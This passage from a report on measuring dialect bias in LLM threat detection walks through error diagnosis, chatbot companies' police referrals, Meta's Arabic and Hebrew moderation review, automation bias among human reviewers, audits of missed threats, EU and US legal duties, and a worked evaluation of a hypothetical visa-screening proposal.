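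Estimating item difficulties takes many models, so an evaluator with only one system can't repeat this analysis. They can still list the messages whose label changed between dialect versions and ask native speakers what those messages have in common. If most contain the same few words, the evaluator should test more messages with those words. If the messages have nothing in common, a general difference in threshold or comprehension is more likely.

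### Choosing the next test

The table lists the most likely cause for each pattern of errors. More than one row may apply to the same gap.

| Pattern of errors | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| More false positives and fewer misses in one dialect | A lower rater threshold for that dialect | Check calibration, then try a different cut-off on new texts |
| More of both errors in one dialect | Poor comprehension, harder texts or wrong labels | Ask who would do what to whom, and have experts relabel a random sample |
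| The gap nearly disappears after composition adjustment | Different texts | Compare matched messages in both dialects |
| The gap remains at every level of agreement | The system or the annotators | Have each group label some of the other's texts |
| The gap changes when another group supplies the labels | Different annotators | Use linking texts to estimate each group's threshold |
| Errors fall mostly on one kind of text, such as curses | A different meaning of the label | Add that case to the definition, relabel the texts and rerun the system |
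| A few messages change label between dialect versions | Particular words, or a translation that changed the message | Have native speakers compare the versions, then test more messages with those words |
| The gap appears only after machine translation | The translator | Compare the original with professional and machine translations |
| The system gives almost every text the same label | The prompt or the cut-off | Change it and repeat the test before comparing dialects |

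## Deciding whether the judgments may inform a consequential decision

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on how the judgments are used. If a system flags 3% of harmless Moroccan posts as threats and a flag only moves a post up a reading list, the errors mainly waste moderators' time. If the user's name is sent to the police, each error may lead to a search or an arrest.

| Use | What a false positive can do | What a miss can do |
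|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts for review | A moderator reads a harmless post sooner | A threat waits longer, or nobody reads it |
| Removing a post | The writer loses the post and may get a penalty on the account | The threat stays online |
| Referring a user to police | Officers question, search or arrest someone harmless | The police don't hear of a planned attack |
| Immigration or security screening | A traveller loses a visa or faces detention | An official overlooks someone dangerous |

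A platform can restore a deleted post, though often too late to matter. Nobody can give back time in a cell.

### Chatbot companies that refer users to police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent conversations on ChatGPT. Automated tools, including classifiers and "reasoning models", flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then read it in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reasoning models are LLMs, so this confirms that OpenAI uses LLMs to find possible cases, while people decide whether to refer them to police.

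OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the countries, the number of arrests, a total for any earlier period or the number of conversations it had screened. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate how often the referrals were wrong in any language. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but has not listed the figures it will contain.

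*Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reports that a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil told ChatGPT he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The state police received the case on 16 June 2026 and arrested him three days later, believing he would act the next day. After he had spent 54 days in custody, a court released him because the police had not finished their investigation, but it ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and, according to Rijo, argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

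In a contrasting case in Canada, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. The following February, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees had reviewed the conversations, according to The Next Web (2026). The company banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to the Canadian government that staff had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required.

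In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software flagged the account, and people applying a rule decided not to refer it. OpenAI has since loosened that rule, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. Under the looser rule, OpenAI will probably report more attackers, but also more people who would never have hurt anyone. The company has published no figures on either effect.

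The rule also requires a prediction about a person, which a threat label can't provide. A model could label every message correctly and still predict poorly who will attack.

Anthropic also refers users to law enforcement. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reports that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after describing violent ideas to the company's chatbot, Claude. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the commentator Brinsa (2026) describes a second referral within six weeks, this time of a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa objects that the company has published no threshold for either referral.

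### Monitoring by US agencies

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI systems, which is the best public record of what its agencies use. According to FedScoop, one entry shows that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses commercial LLMs to review and categorise the tips it receives. FedScoop also reported that a revised version of the inventory lists an ICE translation service as in operation, with a start date of June 2025. If an Arabic tip passed through both, they would form a translate-then-classify system, but the published entries don't establish that ICE connects them.

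Customs and Border Protection uses a tool called Babel on the social media posts of particular travellers. According to Immigration Impact, Babel combines translation, image recognition and text detection to help analysts find possible threats. This confirms that security screening uses AI, but not that it uses an LLM.

Evidence on ICE's wider monitoring comes mostly from contracts and a court case. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that the agency asked contractors to watch nine platforms in real time and log criticism of it every day. ICE then hired Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. What the contractor delivers may differ from what the agency wanted to buy, and the report doesn't establish that an LLM reads the posts. Krištopaitytė's *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (2026) reports that two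 ICE units monitor public posts and that a lawsuit alleges this violates the First Amendment.

None of these sources gives an error rate for Arabic or any other language. Contractors build most of DHS's AI systems, and New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the contractor-built systems came with any performance information.

### The review of Meta's Arabic and Hebrew moderation

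The most detailed outside review of a deployed system concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Palestinians complained that Meta was deleting their posts. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation, asked for an investigation into whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to investigate.

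BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people, examined internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions. It found errors of both kinds in both languages, with a different balance in each:

- **Arabic.** Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content. It also missed some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.
- **Hebrew.** Internal interviews and documents indicated that Meta missed more violating content in Hebrew. It had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators just before the fighting.

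A per-user number is different from a false positive rate. If Arabic speakers posted more, or posted more about armed groups, the number per user could be higher even if the system treated comparable posts alike. BSR acknowledged that it had no data on how often people broke the rules in each language, or "ground truth" for how much Meta should have removed. Its review is good evidence that harmful errors occurred and that Arabic speakers bore more of the wrongful removals, but it can't show how large the gap in error rates was.

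The review also suggested two causes related to dialect. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to moderators who didn't understand the dialect, and its classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. These problems may have made each other worse, because the classifiers learned from moderators' decisions. If a moderator from another country misread a Palestinian expression, the classifiers could learn the misreading and apply it to everyone who used the expression.

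Some of the harm had causes other than language models. An employee at an outsourcing company copied terms from a US sanctions list and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to refer to one of the holiest mosques in Islam. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations also affected Palestinians more, even when enforced correctly, because Hamas governed Gaza. BSR found several instances of unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

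Meta undertook to carry out ten of the 21 recommendations and parts of four more. It agreed to study six and rejected one. By June 2025 it counted 16 as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action (Meta (2025)). Its definition of "complete" includes partial implementation, and the two recommendations about dialect show why the details matter:

- **A classifier for each dialect.** BSR asked Meta to assess whether this was feasible. Meta did so and chose to add software that identifies the dialect instead (Meta (2023)). It counted the recommendation as complete, although identifying a dialect does nothing by itself to make judgments about it more accurate.
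- **Sending posts to moderators who know the dialect.** Meta launched such a system in November 2024. It expects fewer errors but has published no error rates from before or after the change.

Meta also reduced the consequences of some mistakes. Since 2023, Facebook has restricted what a user can post starting at the seventh violation instead of the second. Meta (2024) says it now removes unclear references to certain banned events or ideologies without counting them against the user. A false positive still leads to the post's removal, but it is less likely to lead to restrictions on the account.

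Outside groups remained sceptical. The Palestinian digital rights organisation 7amleh welcomed Meta's new Hebrew classifier but asked for data on its accuracy. Two years after the review, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* argued that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and too little inflammatory speech in Hebrew. That criticism came too early to show whether the dialect routing worked.

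### When human review catches the model's mistakes

Agencies and companies often answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. DHS classed some AI uses as having no impact on people's rights because a human reviews the output. Just Security objects that the output can still contribute to an investigation or prosecution, and that people tend to defer to automated results.

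Experiments in other fields show how strong that tendency can be and when people resist it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

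De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found better results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A software fault had made a child welfare agency's screening tool display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had information besides the score, including what the caller had reported about the family.

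Neither study concerned threats or language, but together they suggest that reviewers correct a model more reliably when they have independent evidence. A reviewer who sees only a translated sentence and a score of 0.9 has almost none. To judge a possible threat in Moroccan Arabic independently, a reviewer must be able to read the dialect and see the original post and the conversation around it. They should also record their own answer before seeing the model's.

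OpenAI's reviewers see the surrounding conversation, but in describing their training, the company doesn't say which languages they read. Meta accounts for dialect by routing posts to the moderators "most likely" to understand them, which doesn't guarantee that they will.

Review can also create a gap in error rates that the model didn't have. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts in both Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong Egyptian flags but only 40% of the wrong Moroccan ones, because few of them know Moroccan. After review, the false positive rate is 0.2% for Egyptian and 0.6% for Moroccan.

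An evaluator should measure the reviewers and the model together. The test needs flagged posts with known correct labels, including wrong flags in every dialect. Half of the reviewers see the model's label and half don't. If the reviewers who see the label uphold many more wrong flags than the others, they are deferring to the model. If both groups uphold wrong flags mostly in one dialect, the more likely cause is that they don't know that dialect well enough.

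### Finding the threats that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged messages reveals false positives but not the threats the system missed. Suppose a system screens a million Moroccan messages and flags 30,870, of which reviewers confirm 900 as threats. Its precision is 2.9%, whether it missed 100 threats (10% of all threats) or 900 (half of them).

BSR noted that in 2021 Meta had no specific measure of the violating content it failed to remove, because such content is harder to count than wrongful removals.

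The only direct way to estimate how many threats the system missed is to have native speakers label a random sample of the messages it did not flag. When threats are rare, that sample has to be large. In the example, the system left about 969,000 messages unflagged.

| Unflagged messages labelled | Threats found | Estimated threats missed, with 95% limits | Share of all threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
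| 3,000 | 0 | 0 (up to about 970) | 0% (up to 52%) |
| 30,000 | 3 | 97 (20–280) | 10% (2–24%) |

The first row shows that reviewers can read 3,000 messages without finding a threat even when the system misses more than half of them. An audit this small therefore can't establish that the system misses almost nothing. An agency that can't afford 30,000 labels can use a weighted sample instead. It needs a separate audit for each variety, because a sample from the whole stream will mostly contain messages in the most common one.

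Audits should also cover reviewers' decisions to dismiss a flag or not to tell the police. OpenAI's staff banned the Tumbler Ridge account but didn't refer it to the police. A check of unflagged conversations would have missed this case because the account had already been flagged. Another team should reread a random sample of such cases without knowing what the first reviewers decided.

Victim reports and later attacks will reveal some further threats that the model missed. These sources are a poor substitute for a random audit because many people never report a threat, and people who distrust the police may report the fewest.

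### Comparing the system with the people it would replace

The first argument for these systems is the number of messages. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. On peak days in May 2021, Meta's caseload rose to as much as ten times its usual level, when the company already had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers. No person will read most messages unless software selects them. Software is also fast. If the Brazilian police were right about the farmer's plans, a referral a week later would have come too late for his son. Targets also can't protect themselves from a plan they have never seen, such as one someone discusses only with a chatbot.

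One argument against using LLM judgments to justify coercive action is that threats are rare. When one message in a thousand is a threat, even a good system flags far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Even a correct label shows only what someone wrote, not whether they intend to act on it. A model's mistakes can also affect more people than a police officer's, because a model that misunderstands an idiom can flag everyone who uses it. The people it flags may not learn why, and those who write in a poorly tested dialect will have the most errors to contest.

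Human judgment is also imperfect. Moderators misread dialects, annotators disagree about threats, and in 2017 police officers arrested a man over a mistranslated greeting without asking an Arabic speaker to read it. Whether a model improves on human judgment depends on how people would judge the speech without it, which varies by use.

**Ranking.** Without a model, moderators often read reports in order of arrival. If they can read 600 of the 30,000 reports they get each day, they will reach about 2% of the threats. Suppose a model puts 80% of the Egyptian threats and 60% of the Moroccan ones among the first 600. Moroccans are then protected less well than Egyptians, but far better than before. The operator should try to narrow the gap, but switching the model off would harm both groups.

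When a platform is deciding whether to remove a post, the alternative to a model is a moderator who may not know the dialect, or a keyword list like the one that hid #AlAqsa. A model could well do better than either. Because a platform can reverse a removal, it may be reasonable to let the model remove posts in clear cases, in varieties where it has passed a test, if users can quickly appeal to someone who reads the dialect.

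**Referral to police.** When a threat is public, the target or a witness can report it without a model's flag, and that person often knows the writer and the background. When a threat is made in a private chatbot conversation, there may be no one else to report it. A model's flag can justify review by a qualified person, but it should not be the reason for an arrest. Police need the whole conversation in the original language.

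In immigration and security screening, an officer can interview the traveller, with an interpreter if necessary, and ask what a phrase meant. A model therefore has the least to add in this use, and a mistake here can also be the hardest to contest.

### Legal duties on testing and appeals

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, including some that police use to assess the risk that a person will commit an offence, and systems that assess the security risk of people who want to enter the EU. Developers must test high-risk systems for accuracy on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, taking account of the setting in which people will use them. The Act doesn't mention dialects, but a test with no Moroccan text would hardly be representative for a system that will judge Moroccans. The systems must also allow effective human oversight, and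 the Act mentions the danger of relying too much on their output. People significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation.

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Under the original text, the high-risk duties above were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators have to check the current amended text for the date that applies to them.

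A platform's own moderation is not on the Act's high-risk list. It is covered instead by the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. A platform that removes a post must tell the writer why and whether it used automation. All but the smallest online platforms must also offer a way to complain, and software alone may not decide the complaints. A hosting company that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must inform the authorities.

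The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Arabic isn't one of them, so a platform can comply without publishing its accuracy in Arabic.

In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies come from a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classified 35 of its law enforcement uses as high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way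 to appeal where appropriate.

The rules have gaps. They exempt limited pilot projects, and FedScoop reports that when DHS revised its inventory, it deleted every entry about safeguards for one high-impact system. An agency can also argue that a tool that only gives an analyst leads is not a "principal basis" for what follows. On the right to contest, ICE wrote in a document on social media monitoring that users can opt out by not posting, according to Krištopaitytė.

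The OMB memorandum does not bind private companies. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) responds to the Tumbler Ridge case by proposing a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. A duty to report would make knowing the error rates more important, because a company that risks a penalty for not reporting a threat has a reason to refer doubtful cases.

### An evidence file, applied to a visa proposal

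Before using a threat detector, an operator should collect the evidence for it in one file and let someone outside the project read the file. For example, a hypothetical border agency wants to screen the public posts of Arabic-speaking visa applicants. Software would translate each applicant's last 200 posts into English, and an LLM would score the translations. If an officer who reads only English agreed with a flag, the agency would suspend the application for 90 days.

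| Item | What the file should contain | The agency's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The decision, who makes it and what happens to the person | A 90-day suspension after any upheld flag |
| Definition | The wording that annotators and the model used | Threats of physical harm, but the agency wants to find dangerous people |
| Varieties covered | Every dialect, script and mixture in the real stream | Egyptian and Moroccan tested; Iraqi and Yemeni applicants included without a test |
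| False positive rate, with 95% interval | Results on ordinary harmless posts | Egyptian 4 of 4,000, or 0.1% (0.04–0.26%); Moroccan 12 of 4,000, or 0.3% (0.17–0.52%) |
| False negative rate, with 95% interval | Results on real or realistic threats | Egyptian 20 of 200, or 10% (7–15%); Moroccan 14 of 60, or 23% (14–35%) |
| Worst cell | The weakest combination of dialect, script and language mixing | Moroccan Arabizi with French: 9 of 20 threats missed, or 45% (26–66%) |
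| Translation test | Results on originals, professional translations and machine translations | Machine translations only |
| Reviewer test | The share of known wrong flags that reviewers overturn | Officers reading English: 8 of 50; dialect speakers reading the originals: 43 of 50 |
| Audit of unflagged text | A random sample from each variety, with an interval for the misses | None |
| Limits set in advance | The error rates and gaps at which the operator will not proceed | At most 1% of harmless applicants suspended, in any variety |
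| Appeal route | How people learn of the decision, see the post and reach someone who reads the dialect | A form in English that does not show the post |
| Retesting | The changes that require a new test | Every two years, whatever happens to the model |

The false positive rates look low, but they are rates per post and the agency will judge people. With 200 harmless posts and a 0.1% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

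1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

For an applicant who writes in Moroccan Arabic, the chance of at least one false flag in 200 posts is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or 45%. This assumes that errors are independent, but the same idiom may trigger several flags on one person's posts, so fewer people would be affected. Even if that halved the shares of applicants flagged, they would be far above the agency's limit of 1%. Using the lower ends of the intervals, the shares would be about 8% for Egyptian and 29% for Moroccan.

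Officers are supposed to remove these errors, but in the reviewer test they overturned only 16% of the wrong flags. Dialect speakers who read the originals overturned 86%. Hiring dialect speakers would therefore prevent many wrongful suspensions, but it might not prevent enough. If each wrongly flagged applicant had only one such flag, and dialect speakers upheld 14% of those flags as they did in the test, about 6% of the harmless Moroccan applicants would still lose 90 days (0.45 × 0.14).

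The agency should not adopt the proposal. It exceeds its own limit in both tested dialects, there is no evidence for two others, and an applicant can't effectively contest a post that the agency won't show them. A better translator and better reviewers could fix some of that, but the label would still not match the purpose, because neither an old post that threatens someone nor the absence of one shows whether a traveller is dangerous.

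The same agency also runs a hotline where people report threats they have received, and its staff read the reports in order of arrival. It could try using the model there only to decide which reports staff read first. Dialect speakers would still read every report within a fixed time, however low its score, so the agency could count the threats the model had ranked too low in each dialect. The agency should repeat the test whenever it or its supplier changes the model, the prompt, the translator or the cut-off. It should go back to order of arrival if staff start taking longer than they do now to reach threats in any dialect.
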